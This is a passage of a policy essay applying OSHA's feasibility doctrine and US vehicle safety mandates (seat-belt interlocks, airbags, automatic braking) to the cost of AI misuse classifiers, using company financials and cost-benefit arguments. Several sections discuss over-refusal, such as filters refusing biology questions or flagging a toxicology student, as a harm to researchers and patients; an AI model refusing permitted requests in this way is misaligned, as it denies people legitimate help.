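Judgments about feasibility depend on forecasts, often built on data from the companies that will have to pay for compliance. The best-known case where the forecasts looked alarming is vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic. OSHA regulated it in 1974, and a federal appeals court upheld the standard, ruling that the agency could push the industry to develop new technology.

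Two decades later, the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that then served Congress, reviewed how accurate OSHA's predictions had been. Its report, *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), draws on case studies including *Osha's 1974 vinyl chloride standard*, which compares OSHA's estimates with what happened once companies had adjusted. According to the Cry Wolf Project (1995), an advocacy site, the review showed that the vinyl chloride and cotton dust standards both cost far less than their opponents had predicted.

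Opponents of a rule have a motive to exaggerate its cost, though, so a cost below their predictions shows little. The accuracy of the regulators' own estimates is more informative. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecasts with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace rules. The regulator had overestimated the total cost of 12 and underestimated that of 6.

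The forecast total cost was often too high because the rule achieved less than expected. Suppose an agency predicts that 100 factories will each spend $1 million on filters, but only 60 do, because some already had filters and others ignored the rule. The total cost is $60 million instead of $100 million, even though the agency was right about the price of a filter. The benefits will also be smaller than predicted. Harrington and colleagues found that, per unit of pollution removed, rules by OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were about as likely to have cost more than forecast as less.

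Unexpected inventions made some rules much cheaper, especially those that left companies free to choose the cheapest method and rewarded them for finding it. The standard example is the 1990 programme that made American power stations hold a tradable permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting emissions ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits later sold for about $150. Some other errors came from the way agencies made their estimates. They sometimes estimated the highest plausible cost instead of the most likely one, or failed to update the estimate after softening the rule. In the cotton dust case, OSHA thought the industry's engineers had also made the mistake of ignoring that mills were already replacing old machines with more productive ones.

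An agency underestimates costs when it misses something. In three of five hazardous-waste rules that Harrington and colleagues discuss, the EPA left items such as old batteries and fluorescent lamps out of its estimates because it wasn't sure the rules covered them. The rules did cover them, and when the EPA later exempted these items, it estimated the saving at $200 million. Most forecasts also omit indirect effects, such as the managers' time a rule takes up or the investment it discourages. In some economic models, these effects make the long-run cost to society 30% to 50% higher than what companies spend on complying.

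The record supports scepticism about the highest cost forecasts, particularly where companies have several years to comply and can choose their method. It does not show that safety always costs less than expected. The record is also thin, because agencies have little reason to check their old predictions and may embarrass themselves if they do.

### The doctrine in 2026

The definition in the Cotton Dust case still governs OSHA's limits on toxic substances, but OSHA now has less freedom to interpret the rest of the Act. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means, rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading. Judges could therefore scrutinize the exclusion of respirators more closely, since no statute mentions it. The ruling would also make it harder for an administration hostile to regulation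 to declare that "feasible" means "worth the cost".

Such an administration could cite one ruling, *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), in which the Supreme Court allowed the EPA to compare costs and benefits under a clean-water law that calls for the best available technology. Justice Scalia wrote that the Cotton Dust case had said only that OSHA was not required to make such comparisons, which could imply that it is allowed to. That reading is hard to reconcile with the 1981 Cotton Dust opinion, in which the Court wrote that a standard based on any balance other than the one Congress struck would be inconsistent with the Act.

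Critics also argue that Congress gave OSHA too much power. Stevens warned in 1980 that the Act might unconstitutionally hand over lawmaking power if OSHA didn't have to show a significant risk. An Ohio contractor, Allstates Refractory, revived the argument to challenge OSHA's general authority to write safety standards. The company lost in a federal appeals court in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, though two justices wanted to.

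Deregulation has changed OSHA's work more than these cases have. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for every new one they proposed. That July, OSHA proposed to loosen or remove more than twenty requirements, including some on the respirators that employers must provide for particular toxic substances. To weaken a standard, OSHA has to give reasons that will stand up in court, as it found with the power presses. But it can leave an outdated limit in place for decades by not starting work on a new one, and the courts have rarely forced it to start.

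## Would a feasibility test work for AI safeguards?

A feasibility standard for AI would require developers to run the most protective safeguards the industry can build and afford. As a rule of thumb, OSHA considers a standard affordable if it costs less than 1% of an industry's revenue and less than 10% of its profit. The revenue threshold is fairly easy to apply to AI companies, but the profit threshold is harder to apply because some of the largest companies make no profit.

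### The revenue threshold

If inference takes a share s of a company's revenue and a safeguard has an inference overhead of h, then

cost of the safeguard as a share of revenue = s × h

If inference takes half of revenue, the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would cost about 12% of revenue, which fails a test with a limit of 1% of revenue. A 1% overhead would pass, since it would cost 0.5%. The highest overhead that passes is 1% divided by inference's share of revenue, which is 2% in this example.

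AI companies don't publish s, but their accounts allow a rough estimate. According to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's stock-market filing, Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue. That sum may include training, so 58% is best treated as an upper limit on s. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* gives OpenAI's gross margin as 39% in early 2026, so producing and delivering the product took the other 61% of revenue. Ars Technica's *Leaked financial docs show OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a year* suggests that this kind of cost is mostly inference, since OpenAI lists research and development separately.

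Small companies rarely publish such figures, so the last row of the table describes an invented company that rents chips to run an open-weight model.

| Company | Inference as a share of revenue | Cost of 1% overhead | Cost of 23.7% overhead | Highest overhead that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 50% | 0.5% of revenue | 12% of revenue | 2.0% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 58% at most | 0.6% | 14% | 1.7% |
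| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | about 61% | 0.6% | 14% | 1.6% |
| Invented small company | 80% | 0.8% | 19% | 1.25% |

The uncertainty about s makes little difference to these results. An overhead of 23.7% would pass only if inference cost less than 4.2% of revenue. An overhead of 1% passes unless a company spends more on inference than it earns, as a start-up that gives its product away might. The value of s matters more for safeguards with overheads between these two. If a broad cybersecurity filter had an overhead of 4%, it would fail at Anthropic if s were 58% but pass if s were below 25%.

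Computing is only part of what the small company would pay. If it has $5 million in revenue and spends $4 million on inference, an overhead of 1% would cost it $40,000 a year. But a classifier that adds 1% to a large model's computing might add 5% to a small model's, which would cost the company $200,000. If it also needs an engineer at $200,000 a year to maintain the classifier, the total comes to 8% of its revenue, whereas the same salary would be a negligible share of Anthropic's.

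Accounting choices can also change the result. Anthropic's revenue includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, and the safeguard costs 90 cents. The safeguard costs 0.9% of revenue if the developer records $100, and 1.1% if it records $80. This difference matters for Anthropic because more than 40% of its revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*). The filing doesn't disclose how much Anthropic pays each of them, so an outsider can't easily put the two companies' figures on the same basis. A regulator would have to prescribe one way of counting revenue.

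### Companies without profits

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. A spending limit of 10% of profit doesn't work for a company that is losing money. If the regulator treats the loss as a negative profit, even a one-dollar safeguard fails the test. Ignoring the minus sign would be worse, because OpenAI's allowance would be $1.09 billion and would grow with its losses.

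For Anthropic, the answer depends on which profit figure the regulator uses. Caijing reports an adjusted operating profit of $2.46 billion for the same quarter, but an operating loss of $567 million under standard accounting rules. A safeguard with 1% overhead would cost at most 4% of the adjusted profit and pass, while one with 23.7% overhead could cost as much as 95% and fail. Under the standard rules, there is no profit to measure against, although Anthropic had made a standard operating profit of $974 million a quarter earlier. The later loss came mainly from $5 billion of short-term computing purchases and almost $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching charitable donations, neither of which has much to do with whether Anthropic can afford a filter.

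These companies' losses are also partly a choice. In 2025 OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development and $7.5 billion on producing and delivering its products. If a safeguard rule exempted companies that failed a profit test, a company could escape the rule by training a bigger model, which would also make safeguards more necessary.

A regulator could instead use gross profit, which is calculated before subtracting research spending. At OpenAI's gross margin of 39%, a safeguard with 1% overhead would reduce gross profit by about 1.6%, and one with 23.7% overhead would reduce it by 37%. This test could be applied even to a company that is losing money on purpose. But OSHA's 10% threshold was a rule of thumb for ordinary profit, and nobody has shown that it is right for gross profit.

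A safeguard that failed the thresholds could still prove feasible on a closer look. If inference still took 61% of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter, a 1% overhead would have cost $61 million and a 23.7% overhead about $1.4 billion. OpenAI's loss grew by $800 million between the second and third quarters, which is far more than the 1% overhead would have cost but less than the 23.7% overhead. However, revenue rose by $3.3 billion in the same period, and OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities in the spring.

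So the leading developers could probably have survived running even the 2025 classifiers, especially if all of them had to run similar ones and could raise prices together. Companies that compete on price with hosts of open-weight models would have a harder time, because their customers could switch to an unfiltered copy. An investigation would have to estimate how many customers would switch.

### Is ability to pay the right test?

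In *Against Feasibility Analysis*, the law professors Masur and Posner (2010) argue that regulators should abandon the feasibility standard because it leads to both too much regulation and too little, and has no sound moral justification. Waisman (2016), in *Equity and Feasibility Regulation*, summarises their argument as saying that the standard leads to too much regulation because it doesn't count what consumers lose when prices rise or products disappear, and too little because it allows dangerous practices whenever stopping them would close factories.

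The complaint about too much regulation is weak against a safeguard with 1% overhead, provided that it works and seldom refuses harmless requests, but stronger against one with 25% overhead. Suppose a service earns $4 billion a year and spends half of it on inference. A filter with 1% overhead costs $20 million a year and prevents $90 million of damage. A stricter filter with 25% overhead costs $500 million and prevents $95 million. A feasibility standard requires the stricter filter if the company can afford it, whereas cost-benefit analysis favours the first because the additional $480 million prevents only $5 million more damage.

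False refusals make the problem worse, because a feasibility standard counts them only if they drive away enough customers to threaten the industry. A filter that refused every biology question might pass easily, since most customers rarely ask one. The harm to patients whose treatments arrive later as a result would not appear in the company's accounts. This seems a more serious objection than the one about computing, which is often the smaller burden.

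A feasibility standard can lead to too little regulation when the harm is catastrophic. If a regulator decided that the industry could not survive an overhead of 25%, companies would not have to run the filter. Yet by the break-even calculation, a filter with roughly that overhead is worth running if it removes a tenth of the risk of an epidemic and that risk is above about 1 in 4,600 a year. Waisman quotes Posner and the legal scholar Matthew Adler as writing that "a sufficiently harmful industry should be bankrupted", but a feasibility standard can't lead to that conclusion.

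### Costs that nobody notices

In *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*, a reply to Masur and Posner, David Driesen, a law professor at Syracuse University, defends the standard by looking at who pays. Driesen's example is a $10 million safety measure that saves one worker from a painful death from cancer. If the industry sells a million televisions a year, each costs $10 more and hardly anybody is worse off. If that cost instead closes much of the industry, 10,000 people lose their jobs. Cost-benefit analysis usually treats the two cases alike because the total cost is the same.

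Driesen (2005) argues in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* that pollution concentrates severe harm on a few people, and that costs spread thinly over many consumers can't justify leaving those few unprotected. The exception is a rule that causes widespread shutdowns, because losing a job is also a severe, concentrated harm. People who lose their jobs can also lose friendships at work and their sense of control over their lives, and studies find that some of the unhappiness lasts after they find another job. Driesen therefore favours making rules stricter until shutdowns become widespread.

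AI safeguards fit the first part of this argument well. If the service in the earlier example has 100 million users and passes the whole cost on to them, the filter with 1% overhead would cost each user an average of 20 cents a year, and the one with 25% overhead would cost $5. Few people would notice either amount, though businesses that run thousands of agents would pay much more than the average.

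But the total cost still matters. If all the damage in that example were deaths, valued at $8.75 million each, the stricter filter would cost about $840 million for every additional life saved. That is 84 times as much as in the television example, yet the typical user pays less, so by Driesen's reasoning the cost is still insignificant. If a society approved every precaution on this basis, many unnoticeable costs would add up to a large one, leaving less money for precautions that save more lives. Driesen accepts that the cumulative cost of a whole regulatory programme can matter to legislators, but would not have an agency weigh it for each rule.

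Driesen's concern with concentrated harm also counts against a filter that often refuses legitimate requests. Users share the computing bill, but researchers and patients bear most of the harm from false refusals. Anyone who shares Driesen's concern should therefore worry more about an imprecise filter with 1% overhead than about a precise one with 5%.

The premise that compliance is usually a minor expense may also not hold for AI companies. Driesen notes in *The Feasibility Principle* that environmental compliance often costs industries less than 1% of their profits. At Anthropic, a safeguard with 1% overhead could cost 4% of adjusted profit, and one with 25% overhead could use up all of it. It is also unclear what a shutdown would mean for an AI company, which could withdraw one model and keep its staff. For activities other than manufacturing, Driesen suggests that a regulator might ask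 how strict a rule can become before people widely abandon the activity. For AI, the regulator would ask whether companies would still offer capable models to the public.

### Which method is easier to use?

Masur and Posner also object to how agencies apply the standard. A regulator can change the result by redefining the industry. Regulators also tend to require existing technology instead of pushing companies to invent something better. What companies can afford depends on the rules they already follow, so the order in which an agency issues its rules can determine which ones it adopts.

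The same dependence on order can easily arise with AI safeguards. If inference takes half of revenue, a filter with 1% overhead costs 0.5% of revenue. Four separate rules, each requiring one such filter for a different kind of misuse, would all fall below the revenue threshold. A single rule requiring all four filters would cost 2% of revenue and exceed it.

Driesen replies that cost-benefit analysis has the same practical defects and needs more information. An agency has to estimate how many deaths and illnesses a rule prevents, put a price on them, and decide what to do about effects it can't count. Driesen adds that Masur and Posner never settle on one test, sometimes requiring only that benefits exceed costs and sometimes requiring the agency to choose the option with the greatest net benefit. In the example of the two filters, the stricter one fails both tests. If it cost $90 million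 instead of $500 million, it would pass the first test but still fail the second, because the filter with 1% overhead would have a greater net benefit.

For a safeguard with 1% overhead, Driesen is right that feasibility is easier to judge. The regulator needs the company's accounts and a measurement of the overhead, but doesn't have to guess how many people want to make a virus. At 25% overhead the advantage shrinks, because somebody has to forecast how many customers would leave, whether investors would keep financing losses and how soon engineers could reduce the overhead. Those forecasts are probably still less uncertain than estimates of the risk of an epidemic.

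### Protecting people beyond the point where it pays

In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, the legal scholar Gregory Keating (2018) gives the standard a different moral basis. Cost-benefit analysis treats society as if it were one person who accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, but the people whom a risky activity injures are often not the people who profit from it. Death and disability also take away the basic abilities that people need to lead any kind of life, and few benefits are large enough to make up for that loss. Keating concludes that society should reduce significant risks of serious injury beyond the point where another dollar spent on safety prevents only a dollar of harm, as long as the activity can continue to flourish.

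Keating's argument and cost-benefit analysis will often both favour the safeguard at 1% overhead, but they can conflict at 25%. His argument could support the more expensive filter for a weapons risk, because the victims would be outsiders who lose their lives while customers save a few dollars by using the cheaper one. It gives much less support to an expensive filter against data theft, where most of the loss is money. It also doesn't settle what to do when the filter delays medical research, since disease takes away the same basic abilities as an attack does.

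Waisman puts numbers on the comparison between individuals, using OSHA's limit for hexavalent chromium. Choosing 5 micrograms instead of 10 reduced a worker's risk of fatal lung cancer from 1 in 769 to 1 in 1,521, which by OSHA's valuation was worth more than $4,000 to each worker. The total cost was $112 million, but consumers would probably pay less than $100 each. Waisman concludes that fairness justified the stricter limit, although on plausible assumptions the looser one gave society a larger net benefit.

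The same comparison looks quite different for a weapons filter. In Righetti's scenario of widespread AI help with making viruses, expected deaths from epidemics reach 14,000 a year. A filter that removed a tenth of that risk would save 1,400 lives a year on average, worth about $12 billion at $8.75 million each. Divided among eight billion people, the benefit is about $1.50 per person per year, which is more than the 20 cents each user would pay at 1% overhead but less than the $5 at 25%. No small group has a $4,000 stake, so fairness between individuals adds little to the case for the more expensive filter. The stronger argument for it is that the total benefit of $12 billion far exceeds the $500 million cost.

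A regulator who wanted to follow Keating would need clear authority from Congress. According to Keating, the Supreme Court's decision in *Michigan v. EPA* appeared to create a presumption that agencies must weigh costs against benefits unless a statute provides otherwise.

### How AI differs from a factory

OSHA protects people it can identify. Mill workers breathe cotton dust every day, so doctors can examine them and inspectors can measure the air. Most victims of AI misuse would be strangers to the company, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. They also have no union to sue for a stricter rule, as unions did for textile workers and metalworkers. Unlike cotton dust, attackers respond to safeguards and can switch to models with weaker ones.

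The difference weakens the case for requiring only what an industry can afford. Workers need protection from their employer, but they also need the employer to stay in business. Waisman defends the limit by arguing that a worthwhile activity should continue, and many people do benefit from AI. Still, someone a nerve agent might kill has much less at stake in one AI developer's survival than a weaver has in the survival of the mill.

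A regulator would also find it hard to show a significant risk before an incident. OSHA had evidence of sick workers when it regulated cotton dust and benzene. For an AI-assisted epidemic, the evidence is mostly expert forecasts and an inconclusive laboratory trial. Courts might accept the forecasts as cautious assumptions, but a company would challenge them. Evidence about hacking and fraud is easier to find because criminals have already used AI for both.

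Even if everybody accepted the forecasts, the usual test of significance, which was designed for a few thousand heavily exposed workers, could make a risk to the whole world look insignificant. The 14,000 expected deaths a year in Righetti's scenario amount to a risk of about 1 in 13,000 per person over 45 years. That is much smaller than the 1 in 1,000 that Justice Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. Yet the expected number of deaths is far higher than among the workers covered by any OSHA standard.

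The burden of safeguards also changes much faster in AI. Anthropic's reported computing overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1% in eleven months, while OSHA's health standards took more than six years each on average. OSHA gathers evidence mostly from equipment already in use. A regulator who did the same with the 2025 classifiers and finished in 2031 would tend to produce a rule based on the overhead of systems that companies had long since replaced. Overhead could also rise if companies had to cover new kinds of misuse.

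Finally, somebody has to decide which companies make up the industry. If it consists of three leading developers, one bankruptcy would transform competition, so a regulator might hesitate to impose a cost that would be acceptable in an industry of 500 firms. If it includes Google's other businesses, almost any filter looks affordable. If it includes every company that hosts a model or builds an application on one, it has thousands of members, and the typical one may be unable to use the most efficient safeguards. A business that only buys access to a model, for instance, can't run a probe on it.

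An AI regulator could make exceptions, as OSHA does, and set different requirements for developers, hosts and application builders. But when OSHA gives aircraft painters a looser limit, the added risk falls on the painters, who can wear respirators. If an AI regulator exempts a small host because it can't afford a filter, attackers anywhere can use that host's model to harm people who have no connection to the host.

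## What do vehicle safety mandates show about costs paid on every trip?

In older safety law, the closest counterpart to a filter's computing is probably the weight of a car's safety equipment. A buyer pays for airbags and door beams once, but the car burns extra fuel to carry them on every trip. The US government has estimated both costs for cars built since 1968. It has also dealt with safeguards that infuriated drivers and some that manufacturers thought impossible to build.

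### What the 1966 law asks

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Transportation Department, sets federal safety standards for new vehicles under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. The law's current text, reprinted in OpenJurist's *49 USC 30111*, also requires the agency to consider whether a standard is "reasonable, practicable, and appropriate" for the type of vehicle.

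Those words don't mention money, but they allow NHTSA to consider it. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that NHTSA should look at a standard's costs as well as its benefits, but reminded the agency that "Congress intended safety to be the pre-eminent factor". Cost therefore matters more here than under OSHA's law on toxic substances, where it counts only if it threatens an industry. Since 1981, presidents have also ordered agencies such as NHTSA to analyze the costs and benefits of every major rule.

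Lower courts have worked out what "practicable" and "objective" mean. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court held that NHTSA can require technology that nobody has fully developed. But it sent the standard in that case back to the agency because NHTSA had described the crash-test dummy so loosely that two laboratories could get different results from the same car. In 1978 another appeals court suspended parts of a braking standard for heavy trucks. Manufacturers had met it with antilock brakes that often failed on the road, and the court concluded that the standard had not been practicable when it took effect.

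### The price and the weight

NHTSA's contractors estimate costs by taking vehicles apart, weighing each part and working out the materials and labour that went into it. NHTSA then multiplies the result by 1.51 to cover overheads and the dealer's markup. *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons, 2024) combined these studies for all the federal standards. Safety equipment covered by the standards added $2,428 and 239 pounds to the average 2019 passenger car, or 9.2% of its price and 7.2% of its weight. Antilock brakes were the most expensive item at $402, followed by frontal airbags at $365.

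To turn weight into fuel, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, assume that fuel use rises with a car's weight to the power of 0.8. The average 2019 car weighed 3,565 pounds in the government's fuel test and travelled 29.90 miles per gallon. Without the safety equipment it would have weighed 3,326 pounds:

miles per gallon without the equipment = 29.90 × (3,565 ÷ 3,326)^0.8 ≈ 31.61

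The equipment therefore makes the car burn 5.7% more fuel per mile. Someone who drives 14,700 miles in the first year uses 26.6 extra gallons, which cost $57 at the 2019 price before tax. Simons and colleagues print $76 because of a subtraction error. Elsewhere they assume that cars on real roads get only 80% of their test fuel economy, which would raise the $57 to about $71. Over the 179,000 miles they expect the car to last, it burns about 406 extra gallons, which cost $870 at the same price. This adds roughly a third to what the buyer paid for the equipment.

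The table shows how these costs have grown. Prices are in 2019 dollars, and the cost columns describe the average new passenger car. The last column counts people saved by the equipment on all cars and light trucks then on the road, including pedestrians and cyclists.

| Year | Price of safety equipment | Added weight | Extra fuel per mile | Estimated lives saved that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
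| 1968 | $352 | 34 lb | 0.7% | 812 |
| 1980 | $570 | 79 lb | 2.1% | 4,576 |
| 1990 | $912 | 101 lb | 2.6% | 11,806 |
| 2000 | $1,632 | 160 lb | 4.0% | 22,247 |
| 2010 | $2,270 | 200 lb | 4.8% | 26,645 |
| 2019 | $2,428 | 239 lb | 5.7% | 40,099 |

The fuel penalty built up from dozens of small additions. The heaviest item in Simons's list, the structure and padding that protect people in side impacts, weighs 39 pounds and adds less than 1% to fuel use. If the law had capped the extra fuel for each item at 1%, every item would have passed, and cars would still burn 5.7% more. Limiting the overhead of each AI safeguard would likewise fail to limit the total.

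The percentage also overstates the recent increase. Between 2000 and 2019 the penalty rose from 4.0% to 5.7%, but the extra fuel burned per 100 miles rose only from 0.169 to 0.181 gallons. The percentage rose mostly because cars became more efficient, just as an unchanged filter looks more burdensome when an AI model becomes more efficient.

### Do the benefits justify the cost?

Simons and colleagues put the total cost of the equipment at $38 billion in 2019 and the benefits at $882 billion, or 23 times as much. The benefits include 1.9 million injuries prevented or made less severe. When they leave out lost quality of life and count only losses such as medical bills, lost work and damaged property, the benefits are $193 billion, about five times the cost.

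The fuel part of that $38 billion looks too low. It is $1.4 billion for all cars and light trucks on the road, but by the per-vehicle figures above, those sold in 2019 alone would account for about $0.9 billion, and they were a small share of the fleet. Even if the fuel cost were ten times higher, total costs would be about $51 billion, still far below either estimate of the benefits.

It's harder to say how much of the benefit is due to the law. Simons and colleagues credit the standards with 27,723 of the 40,099 lives saved in 2019, and manufacturers' voluntary choices with the rest. They treat the share of new vehicles that had the equipment just before NHTSA proposed a standard as voluntary, and credit the standard with all later growth. That probably gives the law too much credit. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was on 17% of new light trucks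 in 2004 and 49% in 2007, five years before all of them had to have it. Some of the remaining trucks would surely have got it without a rule. On the other hand, companies sometimes install equipment early because they expect a rule.

### The car that refused to start

In 1974, most new American cars would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. NHTSA had wanted automatic protection, such as airbags, that works without any action by the occupant. But for cars built from August 1973, it let manufacturers use belts with this "ignition interlock" instead, and nearly all did.

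The interlock got more people to wear belts. Leon Robertson of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, observed drivers on the road and found that about 59% of those in 1974 models were belted, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. But a bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. Faulty sensors stranded people who had buckled up, and many owners disconnected the system.

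Drivers complained to Congress. In October 1974, about a year after the first of these cars went on sale, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks or even accepting them as a way to meet a standard. It also banned the agency from requiring any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds, a limit Congress didn't lift until 2012.

The reaction probably led to many more deaths than the interlock's faults did. Cars already had belts, so getting people to wear them would have needed almost no new equipment, yet Simons and colleagues report that fewer than 15% of people wore them in 1983. Use had risen above 80% by 2007, after states had made wearing belts compulsory. A gentler reminder would have been less effective but might have lasted. In 2000, Ford introduced a chime that repeated until the driver buckled up, and IIHS researchers found belt use of 76% in cars with the chime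 and 71% in similar cars without it.

An AI filter that flags a toxicology student as a poisoner makes the same kind of error as an interlock that registers a dog as a passenger. The interlock had a political disadvantage that most filters don't, because it affected nearly every driver on every trip, while Anthropic's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A regulator who required every chatbot to be as strict about all subjects as Fable 5 was about biology would be much closer to the situation of 1974, and might lose the power to require filters at all.

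### Almost thirty years of argument over airbags

NHTSA first proposed automatic protection in 1969, issued a requirement in 1970 and then postponed it repeatedly. In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspended it in favour of a trial with up to 500,000 cars, fearing that the public would reject airbags as it had rejected the interlock. His successor, Brock Adams, revived the requirement a year later, with deadlines starting with 1982 model cars. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes.

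NHTSA had expected airbags in most cars, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, mostly a type that owners could easily detach and leave hanging. The Reagan administration then dropped the requirement, arguing that it would cost around $1 billion and might achieve little because people who disliked belts would unhook them.

State Farm, which insures people against crash injuries, sued. All nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that NHTSA had not justified its decision. If detachable belts were useless, the obvious alternative was to require airbags, and the agency hadn't explained why it rejected that. Five justices also faulted its reasoning about the belts. A person has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic one stays in use until somebody deliberately detaches it, so people who forget about it would still be protected. The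 Court wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and lost, and that NHTSA could not treat the industry's choice of ineffective belts as a reason to drop the rule.

The ruling did not order airbags. In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole again required automatic protection, starting with 10% of cars from the 1987 model year and reaching all of them by 1990. The requirement would lapse if states covering two-thirds of the population first made belts compulsory under laws that met federal criteria, but too few did. Many manufacturers installed motorised shoulder belts, which left the occupant to fasten a separate lap belt that people often forgot. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags. According to its text on govinfo, the government's site for official documents, the Transportation Secretary had until September 1993 to amend the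 standard, and all new cars had to have front airbags from September 1997.

Stubbornness caused part of the delay, but early airbags were also dangerous to some passengers. NHTSA had required bags strong enough to protect an unbelted adult man, and they killed nearly 300 people in otherwise survivable crashes, many of them children and small women. Most of those deaths were in vehicles made before 1998. Manufacturers then switched to weaker bags and later added sensors that detect who is in the seat.

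A rule that lets companies choose the method can therefore fail in two ways. Companies may choose a method that satisfies the rule but achieves little, as with detachable belts. Or the test may represent only some of the people the safeguard affects, so a design that passes can harm others.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not. Twenty manufacturers voluntarily promised in the 2010s to install it. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), they now install it on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, completing the heaviest models this year.

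In 2021, Congress ordered a standard that would set minimum performance for automatic emergency braking as well as require its installation. NHTSA issued it in May 2024. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) summarise its main requirements in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's account of the dispute. A vehicle must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour, and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must brake automatically at up to 90 miles per hour when it is about to hit another vehicle, and at up to 45 when a pedestrian is in the way.

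NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, at a yearly cost of $354 million. That is about $22 for each of the 15.9 million cars and light trucks sold in 2019. The estimated cost is low because most new vehicles already had the sensors, and NHTSA expected them to need mainly better software. At $8.75 million per life, the lives saved would alone be worth about $3.2 billion, nearly nine times the cost.

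The industry mainly objected that the standard is not practicable. Its trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called avoiding all contact at 62 miles per hour "practically impossible with available technology". It also argued that cars would have to brake so early that drivers behind might run into them, which would be the braking equivalent of a false refusal. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which answered the industry's petitions that November, made limited changes and kept the deadline of September 2029. The Alliance's president called this "a disastrous decision" that would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

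The Alliance sued in the D.C. Circuit on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The court put the case on hold in February so that the Transportation Department could review the standard, and the case was still on hold in April 2026. On 24 November 2026 the department proposed to move the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline remains until the agency adopts the change, and the public has 60 days to comment, though NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound final. NHTSA is also asking for evidence on whether the standard is practicable and how often vehicles brake when they shouldn't.

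In early government tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light, which gives the manufacturers some support. But those tests can't show what 2029 models will be able to do, and the 1972 Chrysler decision allows NHTSA to require more than current cars achieve. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) objects that the industry already had more than five years, and that some form of the technology is in 90% of new cars. NHTSA estimates that the rule would save 360 lives a year, so a two-year delay would eventually mean about 720 more deaths, though fewer if companies improve their systems anyway.

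Carmakers installed the equipment under a voluntary promise, but the dispute is about how well it has to work. Most large AI companies also already have filters, so a law that only required a filter would change little.

### Were the forecasts right?

Airbags turned out cheaper than the Department of Transportation expected. In 1984 it forecast that front airbags for the driver and passenger would cost about $320 a car in mass production, which is more than $600 in 2019 dollars. Simons's estimate for 2019 is $365, even though modern airbags have more sensors and can vary how forcefully they inflate. Simons attributes such declines to companies finding better designs, suppliers and assembly methods as they make more of a part.

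Stronger roofs, by contrast, seem to have cost more than forecast. The Truth About Cars' *New NHTSA Rollover Rules* (2009) describes a standard that required roofs to resist more weight in a rollover. NHTSA expected it to add about $54 per vehicle for the design, plus $15 to $62 for extra fuel. At the upper end, the fuel would cost more than the equipment. Simons estimates the equipment cost at $103 on a 2019 car. Inflation would raise the original $54 to only about $65, but the two estimates may not use the same baseline, so the overrun could be smaller than it appears. The forecast industry-wide cost was $1.4 billion to save 135 lives a year, or about $10 million per life before counting prevented injuries, so an error of this size could change the result of a cost-benefit analysis.

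Forecasts of benefits can go wrong too. In 1977 NHTSA expected automatic protection to save about 12,000 lives a year. It later credited frontal airbags with saving about 2,800 lives in 2017. The number is lower mainly because far more people now wear seat belts, which prevent many of the deaths that airbags would otherwise have prevented. An AI safeguard could lose value in the same way if, for example, companies that make DNA got better at screening orders for dangerous sequences.

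### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

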